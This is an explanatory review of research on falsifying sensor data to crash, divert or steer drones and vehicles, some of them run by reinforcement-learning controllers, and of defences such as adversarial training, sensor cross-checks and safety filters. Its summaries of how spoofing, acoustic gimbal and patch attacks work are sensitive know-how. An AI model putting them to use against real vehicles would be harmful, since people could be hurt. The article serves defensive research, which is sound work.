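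The attacker needs an identical drone or flight controller to study and a way to reach the wiring between the sensor and the autopilot. Meeting both requirements is much harder than sending a false satellite signal. Erba and colleagues tested the sensor faults on real hardware, but the crashes happened only in simulation.

Xie and colleagues used their patterned umbrella to make real drones crash. They flew each of three commercial models ten times. The two lightest crashed in 60% and 80% of flights, starting from a following distance of about 2 metres. The third, a DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away, never crashed, but in 60% of flights it came within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, but from a test in which a person carried the drone and moved it as the tracking software would have.

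The umbrella is a poor weapon because it draws the drone towards the person holding it. Xie and colleagues point out that a person being stalked by a drone could use the method to capture it. These drones did not use RL policies, and the evidence of crashes under RL policies still comes from simulation.

### Drones diverted over the Baltic states

Real attack drones have strayed many times in 2026 during Ukraine's strikes on north-western Russia. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks but injured nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert the drones from targets in Russia.

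Höller calls this statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. But it comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war and had an obvious interest in explaining why its drones had hit a friendly country. Ukraine's later statements were less definite. *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that after a drone crashed there on 18 October, damaging a moving car but not harming the person inside, the foreign ministry said only that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone.

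On the night of 10–11 November, at least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states. Drone alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, but Sytas and Golubkova found no reports of injuries (*Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has not settled on one cause for the Ukrainian drones entering Estonian airspace. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), he counted 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones falling on Estonian territory, while Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia. The possible causes he listed include mistakes in setting the drones' routes and electronic or physical interference by Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia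 on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

Thirty-nine out of thousands would be a small number if Russia could steer these drones wherever it liked. But the count doesn't measure how often interference worked, because it leaves out drones that went off course and came down in Russia.

"Electronic warfare" is also a broad term that covers both jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. A jammed drone loses its satellite position and drifts, while a spoofed drone follows a false position. The officials' public statements do not establish which happened, so these incidents are only suggestive evidence about false data.

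The reports provide no evidence about learned control, because none describes the drones' controllers. The drones were already weapons before they strayed. If Ukraine's account of the May strike is right, Russia sent an armed drone to the wrong country, but nothing in the reports shows that Russia chose the building, and an empty fuel depot would have been an odd target.

### Steering towards a chosen target

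In a second experiment, Erba and colleagues tried to steer the simulated drone rather than crash it. They trained an RL agent to decide, moment by moment, whether to interrupt the inertial readings. Only the attacker used RL, and the drone again ran ArduPilot's conventional control software. In the sample flights the paper shows, the drone veered left or right off its straight route, towards the attacker's chosen location, without triggering the failsafe.

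This is a significant advance over making a drone crash, but the paper doesn't report how often the drone reached the chosen location or how close it came. An attacker who can make a drone turn left is still far from being able to make it hit a particular person.

The agent also had information that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. It received the drone's true position, orientation and velocity, and the speed of each motor. Radar could supply the position, but motor speeds are much harder to measure from the ground. Erba and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which taking control of a drone through satellite spoofing was challenging and required the attacker to adjust the false signal in real time.

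Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) came closer to choosing a person in *Banshee*, which describes an attack on drones that film and follow someone. The drone's camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses its own motion sensor to hold the picture steady. Sound can make that sensor register movement that isn't happening. The mount then corrects for the false movement, which shifts the picture, and the tracking software may mistake a second person for the one it was following.

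In simulation, the drone switched to the attacker's chosen person or object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. The paper's headline success rate of 93.6% counts both outcomes, although losing the target gives the attacker no control over where the drone goes next. In bench and flight tests with a real commercial drone, the overall success rate was 95.5%.

For the main version of the attack, the attacker needs an identical gimbal to study, a device attached to the victim's drone, and sensors that track the drone and both people throughout. The second person must be near the first, with nobody else around. Li and colleagues also tested a version with fewer requirements. Both versions make the drone follow the wrong person, but it still tries to keep its usual distance from that person.

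Claims of control can go well beyond the results. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, wrote that a drone carrying a printed image would be able to gain "full control" over another drone's movements. In later laboratory flights, with no person present for it to follow, the targeted drone was on average 0.47 metres from the path the attacker wanted, only 0.1 metres closer than when it was following a person.

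The best average error in those flights was 0.34 metres. If the metre-wide path was shaped like a sine wave, a drone that hovered at its centre and ignored the attacker would have done slightly better, with an average error of about 0.32 metres. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the high errors to drag from the printed images, which kept the attacking drone from moving fast.

None of these experiments steered an RL policy to a chosen target by falsifying its measurements. The simulated insurance fraud did make an RL controller hit a chosen vehicle, but it did so by tampering with the controller's training, and the sensor readings were accurate.

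In a platoon, false data on gaps, speeds and accelerations can cause a rear-end collision, which could kill people at motorway speed, but it cannot make a lorry leave its lane and drive into a crowd. The attacker would also have to mislead or take over the steering to do that, and the platoon experiments did not test this.

### Why an attacker might want someone else's vehicle

An attacker can often use their own drone instead of deceiving someone else's, which is a strong objection to the idea of weaponising a drone with false data. The experiments support this objection. In the flying-patch attack, the attacker already has a drone flying next to the victim's. In the main version of Banshee, someone has to attach a device to the victim's drone, for instance while posing as a maintenance technician, and a person with that much access has simpler ways to tamper with the drone.

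One advantage a hijacked vehicle can still have over the attacker's own drone is access. A drone owned by the police or an inspection company can fly near people or buildings where a stranger's drone would attract attention. Xie and colleagues note that police departments in the United States already use drones that track people. This advantage is greatest if the attacker can steer the drone precisely, but precise steering is the outcome with the weakest evidence.

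Mass adds more to the danger from road vehicles than from small drones. During one umbrella test, the DJI Mini 4 Pro was flying forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 5.6. It weighs about a quarter of a kilogram, so its kinetic energy was about 4 joules. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules, and a loaded lorry has far more. Few attackers could match that with a drone they bought themselves. However, anyone who can drive has access to a car and could use it as a weapon without falsifying its sensor data.

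That leaves deniability, which could matter most to a state. After the strike in Latvia, the Latvian defence minister lost his job, and Ukraine had to explain itself to an ally. If Russia did divert the drones, others suffered much of the political damage. Examining the wreckage may not settle whether it did. Herem said the surviving parts found in Estonia did not contradict Ukraine's assurance that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, but either interference or a routing mistake could still have brought them there.

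An attacker can also obtain deniability without false data. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reports that Lithuania's defence minister warned in August 2026 that Russia could use recovered Ukrainian drone parts to stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure. Such an operation would let Russia choose the target and blame Ukraine without deceiving a drone in flight.

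## Training controllers to withstand false measurements

Designers can prepare a policy for false measurements by training it against a simulated opponent, penalising it when small changes in its observations cause large changes in its actions, or teaching it to identify which sensor is wrong. These methods can limit the harm from false data, but they don't stop the data from reaching the controller.

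### Training against an opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes adversarial training as a game between a policy and an opponent that also learns. At each step the policy chooses an action, the opponent chooses a disturbance, and the simulator calculates the next state from both. The policy receives the reward *r* and the opponent receives −*r*. The designers want the policy whose worst case is best:

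maximise over policies [ minimise over opponents (expected *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …) ]

Here γ is the discount factor. In practice, the two sides take turns learning. Recent work such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this game.

In the 2017 experiments, an opponent applied extra forces to simulated robots during training. The resulting policies coped better with changes in friction and mass, and they performed better than ordinary policies even without those forces. This training is good preparation for wind or a heavy load, but it doesn't expose the policy to false readings.

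*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains a policy against an opponent that falsifies the policy's observations. While the policy is held fixed, finding the most damaging falsifications is an RL problem, so the opponent can learn to do it. The policy then trains against that opponent, and the two steps repeat. Policies that remember earlier observations could be more robust, probably because a false reading is easier to recognise when compared with earlier ones.

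Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium between the controller and its adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) warns that this equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks. A trained policy may therefore defend well against the adversaries it faced in training but poorly against others.

Simple versions of adversarial training can also ruin a policy. Zhang and colleagues falsified the observations of their simulated walking robots on half of the training steps. The resulting policies earned less than a tenth of the normal reward even with accurate observations, and they did worse under attack than policies trained without falsified data. A Pong policy trained similarly scored 10 instead of 21 in normal play and still got the lowest possible score under attack.

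The choice of falsifications may be partly to blame. For the robots, the attack picked the false observation that looked worst by the policy's value estimate. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the damage depends on the action the policy then takes in the true state. A driver who sees a false image of a crash ahead will brake, which may be harmless, whereas a false image of an empty road looks much better but is usually more dangerous.

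### Penalising abrupt changes in action

Zhang and colleagues' own method needs no opponent that learns. Their ceiling on the total loss depends on how much a false observation can change the policy's action, so they penalise that change during training. For a policy with one continuous action, the penalty is

½ × the sum over visited states of the largest [(μ(false) − μ(true)) / σ]²

where μ is the policy's average action for an observation and σ is the spread of the random variation around it. Suppose a car-following policy has a σ of 0.5 metres per second squared, and a false gap within the permitted error can change its average command by up to 0.6. That state adds ½ × (0.6/0.5)² = 0.72 to the penalty. If the false gap can change the command by only 0.06, the state adds 0.0072. Training then balances the penalty against the ordinary reward.

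To calculate the penalty, the algorithm has to find the largest change in each state. It can use a gradient search with some added randomness, which is quick but can miss the worst case. Alternatively, it can replace the network's nonlinear units with simpler upper and lower bounds and calculate a limit that the true change cannot exceed. Making this limit small guarantees that the worst case is also small for errors within the permitted size.

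The table shows the results for the walking robots. The first number in each cell is the reward with unaltered observations, and the second is the reward under the most damaging of five attacks. The last column shows the results with the gradient search.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | False observations on half the steps | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
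| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty helped every robot, but unevenly. Humanoid lost only 8% of its reward under the worst attack, while Hopper still lost 60%. In Pong, a policy trained with a similar penalty kept its perfect score under an attack that reduced the ordinary policy to the lowest possible score.

A smoothness penalty suits small errors best, because it weakens the policy's response to real changes as well as false ones. A car-following policy that barely reacts to a one-metre error in the measured gap also barely reacts when the gap really changes by a metre, which may be acceptable. But if the sensor might be wrong by 10 metres, as in the earlier braking example, a policy that ignored changes of that size could not hold a 17-metre gap. The penalty also doesn't correct a constant error, so a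 smoother follower would close in more slowly but still settle at the wrong distance.

### Learning which sensor to discount

A policy that can identify which sensor is wrong can resist false readings and still respond fully to accurate ones. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a drone controller to do this in two stages.

The first stage uses a "teacher", a network with information that no real drone would have. The simulator creates the attack, so it can give the teacher details of which sensor is falsified, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The teacher compresses these details, along with the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, into an internal estimate of 20 numbers. The teacher learns to keep enough detail in these numbers to reconstruct the input and identify the type of attack. The estimate also includes a measure of its uncertainty.

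An RL policy learns to fly using only the teacher's estimate. It earns reward for approaching the goal and loses reward for tilting too far or changing its commands abruptly. Because it never receives the raw measurements, a false position measurement can affect its commands only by changing the estimate.

In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same estimate without being told about the attack. It receives the last 200 time steps of the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. These can contain clues, such as a position that drifts in a way that doesn't match the velocity. Training minimises

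(student's estimate − teacher's estimate)² + (action from student's estimate − action from teacher's estimate)² + error in identifying the attack

The middle term matters because two nearly identical estimates can still lead to different actions. The policy does not change between the stages, and in flight it chooses actions from the student's estimates. The teacher is used only in the simulator.

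Vyas and Dey gave their platoon policy more explicit signs of falsified data, namely the residuals of the car's motion and battery. ARMOR's student has to find such signs itself, but it doesn't need a hand-made model of each one.

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on a simulated four-rotor drone. A mission counted as a success if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, and as a crash if the drone exceeded the simulation's safety limits. The hybrid controller in the table switches between an RL policy and a conventional PID controller.

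| Controller | False satellite position | Gradually growing false position |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RL policy | 0% success, 100% crashes | Not reported |
| Hybrid RL and PID | 40% success, 50% crashes | 58.5% success, 22% crashes |
| Adversarial training | 82% success, no crashes | 63.2% success, 18.4% crashes |
| ARMOR | 87% success, no crashes | 80.7% success, no crashes |

Under ordinary spoofing, most of the benefit came from training against attacks by any method, and ARMOR led adversarial training by only five percentage points. Its average lead was about as small across attacks on five different sensors. ARMOR was clearly better when the error grew gradually, the kind of error residual tests are worst at catching, but its average distance from the correct position was then 3.2 metres, compared with about 0.1 metres under ordinary spoofing. A drone could count as successful in this test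 and still be too far off course to fly safely between buildings.

ARMOR also took about half as many training steps as adversarial training, since it doesn't have to train an opponent. But the evidence is from one simulated quadcopter, and Dash and colleagues offer no guarantee that the student's estimate will be right. They leave real flights, other vehicles and theoretical guarantees to future work.

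### Cleaning the observations of a driving policy

A simpler method leaves the policy unchanged and tries to clean its observations. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested this on a learned policy that changes lanes and adjusts its speed in simulated motorway traffic. They passed each observation through three filters and gave the policy the average of the results. One filter adds a little random noise, which can disrupt a carefully calculated falsification. The second is a neural network trained to reconstruct unfalsified observations, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation found in unfalsified data.

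The average collision rate was 0.03 without an attack and 0.50 with one. Each filter alone reduced it to about 0.25, and all three together reduced it to 0.09. The policy's average reward rose from 5.9 to 18.4, still well below the normal 30.6. In a second scenario, with merging traffic, the filters cut the collision rate from 0.69 to 0.02.

These are large improvements for a method that doesn't require retraining the policy. But the attack calculated its false measurements from the policy alone. An attacker who also knew about the filters could look for errors the filters don't remove. The car also drove in ordinary traffic rather than in a platoon, so the result doesn't fill the gap in the evidence on learned platoon controllers.

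### Many drones sharing airspace

Small drones broadcast their satellite-derived positions so that their neighbours can avoid them, which means one drone's false position can mislead the others. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a shared policy for simulated delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone observes up to five others nearby and can slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

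During training, the drone's picture of the traffic is sometimes false. Adversarial training would normally search for the worst false picture, but Zongo and colleagues calculate it with a formula. They use a value network, which estimates the future reward from each traffic situation. For each entry in the picture, such as a neighbour's position or speed,

false entry = true entry − κ × (sign of the slope)

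where κ is the largest permitted error and the slope is how fast the estimated value rises as that entry increases. If the value rises with an entry, the formula lowers the entry as far as it can, and if the value falls, it raises it.

For example, suppose the estimated value rises by 0.002 for each metre increase in a neighbour's position along one axis and falls by 0.01 for each metre per second increase in its speed. If the permitted errors are 60 metres and 2 metres per second, the worst false measurements understate the position by 60 metres and overstate the speed by 2 metres per second. The estimated value then falls by 0.002 × 60 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.14.

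The formula treats the value as linear in each entry, so it can handle the entries separately. For a smooth value function, the approximation error is at most proportional to the square of the permitted errors. In cities, buildings can cause position errors of up to 60 metres. These are not small compared with the 100-metre separation that the drones have to keep, so the approximation may be rough in the situations that matter most.

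The formula also selects the false measurements that make the situation look worst, the same target that Zhang and colleagues criticise. An attacker who wants two drones to collide would do better to make them appear a safe distance apart.

The reward during training depends on the drones' true positions, so a policy gains nothing by keeping a safe distance only on its false picture. Zongo and colleagues also penalise the policy for choosing different actions with the true and false pictures. They prove a limit on the expected loss of value:

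expected loss ≤ [γ*R* / (1 − γ)] × *Q* × √(2*B*)

*R* is the share of steps with a false picture, *Q* is the largest value any action can have, and *B* measures the average difference between the policy's action probabilities with true and false pictures. Even when *B* is 0.0001, the limit is about half of *Q* if γ is 0.99 and *R* is 35%. Like Zhang and colleagues' ceiling, the limit is more useful for deciding what to penalise than for guaranteeing a level of safety.

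In the tests, a near-collision meant that two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The baseline policy, trained only on unfalsified data, had almost none until about 25% of the pictures were false. Above that level, they rose steeply to about 18 per simulated episode when 95% were false. The robust policy had almost none up to about 35% and about five per episode at 95%. This is an improvement, but the "near-zero collisions" at 35% are less impressive given that the baseline also had almost none at 25%.

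The simulated corruption was also easier to handle than real spoofing in one respect. Whether a step was falsified did not depend on the steps before it, so at 35% corruption, any given five consecutive steps had only about a 1 in 190 chance of all being false. A real spoofer can hold a drone on a false course for minutes. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

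Results also vary greatly with the way a simulation creates errors. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a policy trained on accurate data in a similar simulation with about 65 drones per episode. They falsified every observation with errors that hid danger, and varied the size of those errors. The policy had 0.02 near-collisions per episode with accurate data, 0.19 when errors reached a quarter of their maximum size, and 0.67 at full size. These rates are far below 18, so a percentage of "corruption" means little without a description of the errors.

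### Attacks that were not in the training

An attacker may falsify data in ways that the controller was not trained to withstand. To test such a case, Dash and colleagues trained controllers with false data from one sensor and then attacked a different sensor. The table shows the share of successful missions, with crashes in brackets.

| False sensor in training | False sensors in the test | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
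|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Gyroscope | 0% (60%) | 60% (0%) |
| Satellite position | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% (75%) | 50% (10%) |
| Gyroscope | Satellite position | 5% (70%) | 70% (5%) |
| Gyroscope | Satellite position and accelerometer | 5% (80%) | 55% (8%) |

The adversarially trained policy had learned to resist one kind of error but had gained almost no general robustness. ARMOR did much better but still failed in 30% to 50% of missions. Most of these failures were not crashes, and the drone often kept flying without reaching its goal.

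Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, tried to make robustness generalize by increasing the difficulty of training in steps. Their simulated drone flies to a destination among moving obstacles, which broadcast their positions. The policy sets how strongly the destination attracts the drone, how strongly the obstacles repel it, and a direction for avoiding them. A hand-written formula turns these settings into a velocity.

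Training starts with a policy that has already learned to cope with an opponent's interference in its actions. The algorithm then falsifies the observations, using gradients to find harmful errors, and raises the permitted size of the errors step by step. At each step it adjusts the critic, the network that estimates the value of an action, so that its mistakes keep roughly the same pattern as before. The measure of a mistake is the temporal-difference error:

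reward + γ × (estimated value at the next step) − (estimated value now)

To compare two sets of these errors, the algorithm sorts each set and averages the differences between matching entries. For the sets 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.2. Training reduces this distance, and the adjusted critic becomes the reference for the next step. The idea is that very different attacks may disturb the critic in similar ways, so a policy that stays steady under one may also stay steady under another.

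Panda and colleagues then gave the drone a constant false position, an attack not used in training. With their method, it reached its destination in 99% to 100% of missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust methods. The plain policy, trained without attacks, did much worse than the new method but better than the other robust ones, so training for the wrong attack can evidently be worse than not training for attacks.

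Success in this test meant reaching the destination within 500 steps, so the figures don't measure collisions. In a second test, the false position made obstacles seem farther away than they were. Nearly all the policies reached the destination, and the new one took up to 22% fewer steps than the best of the other robust methods. A shorter flight isn't necessarily safer, because this attack tends to bring the drone closer to obstacles. The new policy also had the smallest difference between perceived and true clearance, which is more relevant to safety.

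The constant false position had also played some part in the design. Panda and colleagues compared versions of the controller from three stages of training by how often they came into conflict with obstacles under spoofing, and favoured the version that did best. A fairer test would use an attack that played no part in choosing the version.

They also prove that the loss of reward under a new attack is limited if the attack disturbs the critic in much the same way as the last stage of training did. Designers can aim to meet this condition, but they can't check it for an attack that nobody has seen.

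Robustness to false measurements doesn't protect a drone if an attacker changes its commands after the policy has chosen them. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) altered one type of command at a time, and a controller with ARMOR's design completed only about half of its missions and crashed in about 36% of them.

### The cost of caution

A policy trained to withstand false data may act too cautiously when the data are accurate. In the first stage of Panda and colleagues' training, the opponent controls a fixed share of each action. Raising that share from 10% to 40% made the policy's reward lower and more variable.

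Caution can make traffic less safe. Zongo and Wei tested a method that replaces what each drone observes with the most dangerous situation consistent with that observation. This cut near-collisions by about 90% on average, but with unfalsified signals it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. A drone that slows down for a nonexistent threat can get in the way of the drone behind it. They also expect longer flights and less traffic through the airspace, but they did not measure these effects.

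Several other methods reduced performance little or not at all in normal conditions. ARMOR flew as well as a plain RL policy and a PID controller when its sensor data was accurate. All three walking robots received higher rewards with the smoothness penalty than without it, perhaps because the penalty made training more stable.

When Zongo and colleagues trained with only the penalty for reacting differently to true and false pictures, the policy had many near-collisions even with true data. They solved this by adding a second penalty, which keeps the policy's actions on true data close to those of the original policy. With only the second penalty, near-collisions rose sharply once more than about half of the pictures were false.

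Guarding against false measurements can force a platoon to keep longer gaps. Suppose a follower travelling at 25 metres per second must keep a true gap of at least 17 metres, and its designers assume that the sensor may overstate the gap by up to 10 metres. If the policy can't detect when the sensor is wrong, it has to keep a measured gap of 27 metres all the time. With a standstill distance of 2 metres, this raises the headway from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds and loses much of the road space that the platoon was meant to save.

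## Safeguards that check a controller's actions in operation

Even a carefully trained policy can choose a dangerous action, so designers often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any that fail the check. Engineers can fully analyze a simple filter even when they can't analyze the policy. But the filter also needs measurements, which an attacker may have falsified.

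### Shields

A shield is a set of rules that limits the policy's actions in each situation. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes one built for a learned car-following policy. The shield calculates one minimum braking level from the time headway and another from the time to collision.

| Minimum braking | Time headway | Time to collision |
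|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Half | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

The car applies the larger of these two levels, unless the policy is already braking harder. The shield needs both measures because two cars driving close together at the same speed have no finite time to collision, yet they will probably crash if the leader brakes.

Kuutti and colleagues also used the shield in training, where the policy lost reward whenever the shield intervened. A small network that could not learn to drive by RL alone learned to drive with the shield's help, and it avoided collisions even when they switched the shield off for testing.

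These rules are too cautious for a platoon. At 25 metres per second, the shield starts braking when the gap falls to 40 metres, and at a gap of 17 metres it requires 82% of full braking.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the policy more gradually. Engineers first write the safety margin as a formula, *h*, which is positive when the vehicle is safe and negative when it isn't. For a following gap, a suitable formula is

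*h* = gap − (standstill distance + headway × follower's speed)

The filter then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

With a large margin, the follower may close in quickly. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink any further. The gap changes at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus the follower's, so the condition becomes a limit on the follower's acceleration:

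acceleration ≤ (leader's speed − follower's speed + α*h*) / headway

Suppose the standstill distance is 2 metres, the headway is 0.6 seconds, α is 0.5 per second, and both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second. At a gap of 20 metres, *h* is 3 and the follower may accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 17 metres, *h* is zero and the follower may not accelerate. If the leader then slows by 3 metres per second, the follower must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more.

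The filter leaves permitted actions unchanged and usually replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action. In theory, a vehicle that starts with a positive margin never loses it. This guarantee requires correct measurements, an accurate model of the vehicle, and brakes that can deliver what the formula requires.

Adaptive cruise control was an early use of barrier functions. More recent work, such as *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) and *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), aims to make learned controllers safe in platoons and among connected vehicles.

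### The simplex arrangement

The simplex arrangement replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single actions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) lists its parts as an unverified controller, a certified fallback and a switch between them. In a car, a learned policy could drive until the switch detected danger, and then a simple, verified fallback would take over. Engineers would have to verify the fallback and the switch but not the learned policy.

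The switch must act while the fallback can still prevent a crash. In the earlier braking example, a follower travelling at 25 metres per second that reacts half a second late needs a gap of 12.5 metres, so the switch has to act before the gap is that short. Real switches can react late or miss a danger. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites a method that measures how often a monitor makes these errors and calculates an upper limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period.

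Most of these safeguards check only for immediate dangers such as collisions, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A command can pass these checks and still take the vehicle towards a restricted area. The paper's framework also checks whether the vehicle could still complete its route and stay out of restricted areas.

### When the filter reads the same false gap

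Dash and colleagues argue that shields and barrier functions do not work against falsified sensors. These methods need a definition of unsafe actions, and false data can make an unsafe action look safe. For example, a spoofed drone can leave its route in small steps that each look acceptable.

In the braking example, the sensor overstates the gap by 10 metres, and the barrier filter has the same settings as before.

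| | Honest sensor | Sensor reads 10 m too long |
|---|---|---|
| Gap the filter receives | 17 m | 17 m |
| True gap | 17 m | 7 m |
| Acceleration limit the filter applies | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Acceleration limit for the true gap | 0 m/s² | −8.3 m/s² |

With the false reading, the filter lets the follower hold its speed when the follower should be braking hard. The error becomes more dangerous as the cars slow down, because the filter then permits shorter gaps. At 13.3 metres per second it requires a gap of 10 metres, which is what the sensor reads when the two cars are touching, so the filter would permit a collision because the measured gap still meets the requirement.

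A simplex switch would fail in the same way, because it would receive a gap reading of 17 metres, above the 12.5 metres that the fallback needs, and leave the learned policy in control. Even if it switched, a fallback that used the same sensor would follow at the wrong distance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which deals with radio networks, therefore examines whether the switching condition can be evaluated at all when measurements are false.

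*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* notes a general limit from control theory that a supervisor can work only if situations it cannot tell apart do not require conflicting decisions. Here, true gaps of 17 metres and 7 metres produce the same reading, but the first allows a steady speed and the second requires hard braking. A filter with only this sensor must brake in both cases to be safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about filters that share a corrupted camera feed or map with the system they check.

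Dash and colleagues tested a hybrid controller that crashed often. Its RL policy took over in unsafe zones, whereas a simplex design takes control away from the RL policy there, so the crashes are little evidence about simplex. The study did not test a shield or a barrier filter.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Secure Safety Filter*. They flew a real drone around a circuit inside a square six metres wide, with an ordinary barrier filter meant to keep it inside. They falsified one position measurement in four ways, and in three of them the drone left the square. It stayed inside under the fourth, random noise, because the filter's margin was large enough to absorb the errors.

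A large margin can also protect a car. The shield that Kuutti and colleagues built starts braking when the measured gap is 40 metres, so if the sensor overstated the gap by 10 metres, the true gap would still be 30 metres. That is plenty of room, but a platoon with such gaps would lose most of the benefit of close following.

### Giving the filter other sensors

A filter can compare sensors that an attacker would have to falsify separately. If a camera gives a gap of 17 metres and a radar gives 7, the filter can use the shorter gap and brake. This prevents a collision unless the attacker can make both sensors read too long. However, the same rule lets an attacker force the car to brake for no reason by making either sensor read too short.

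The platoon filter that Lyons and colleagues designed uses on-board sensors to limit the effect of radio messages, so false messages alone cannot cause a collision under their assumptions. Designers can also set the filter to keep an extra margin, but this restricts the use of honest messages as well.

Protecting a vehicle is harder when any of its sensors might be false. Tan and colleagues gave their drone's filter eight measurements, two each of position and velocity along both horizontal directions, and assumed that at most one was false. The filter leaves out each measurement in turn and checks whether any recent path fits the other seven within their normal noise. If none does, it discards that combination. It then changes the controller's command as little as needed to make it safe for every position still possible. For example, if the drone could be either 1 metre or 3 metres from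 the boundary, the command must be safe at 1 metre.

With this filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its circuit under all four falsifications, though in one case it stayed further from one side than necessary.

The test was easier than real spoofing. The second set of measurements was a copy of the first, so the two sets matched exactly until the team altered one. The false data also did not reach the autopilot's own position estimate, so the drone could still carry out its commands accurately. Tan and colleagues plan to test separate estimators and physical attacks on the sensors.

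The main weakness is the assumption that only one measurement is false. A counterfeit satellite signal can falsify position in both directions as well as velocity. Two satellite receivers on the same drone would probably both accept the counterfeit signal. A second sensor should therefore work on a different physical principle. A laser scanner, for example, could measure the distance to a wall.

The mathematical guarantee also requires that at least one command is safe for every possible position. When no such command existed, the team's filter commanded the drone to stop. Stopping is reasonable in an empty square, but a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash.

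### Widening the margin

When there is no second sensor, the filter can allow for the largest error it expects. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed this method for systems that estimate their state from camera images or other indirect measurements. If only the gap can be wrong, by at most ε, the limit for the following car becomes

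acceleration ≤ (leader's speed − follower's speed + α × (*h* − ε)) / headway

With an ε of 10 metres and a sensor reading of 17 metres, the acceleration limit is −8.3 metres per second squared, which is what the true gap of 7 metres requires. The follower drops back until the sensor reads 27 metres, the same wasteful gap that a cautious policy needs.

The general version also subtracts an amount that grows with the strength of the command, because an error in the estimated state can make the command's effect harder to predict. As ε approaches zero, the method becomes an ordinary barrier function.

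Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway, where the errors came from imperfect perception rather than an attacker. Engineers can estimate such errors by testing the perception system on sample data, but an attacker could cause errors outside the range they find. The autopilot's residual test does not guarantee a limit on the error either, because errors that pass the test can add up.

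A large ε can also leave the filter with no permitted action. According to Dean and colleagues, designers often let the filter break the condition at a heavy penalty so that it always produces a command. The vehicle then keeps moving, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same caution to the policy's own estimates. Their method, CARRL, works with Q-learning policies, which normally pick the action *a* with the highest estimated future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), in the measured state *s*. CARRL instead considers every state within ε of the measurement:

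chosen action = the *a* with the highest [lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all states *s* within ε of the reading]

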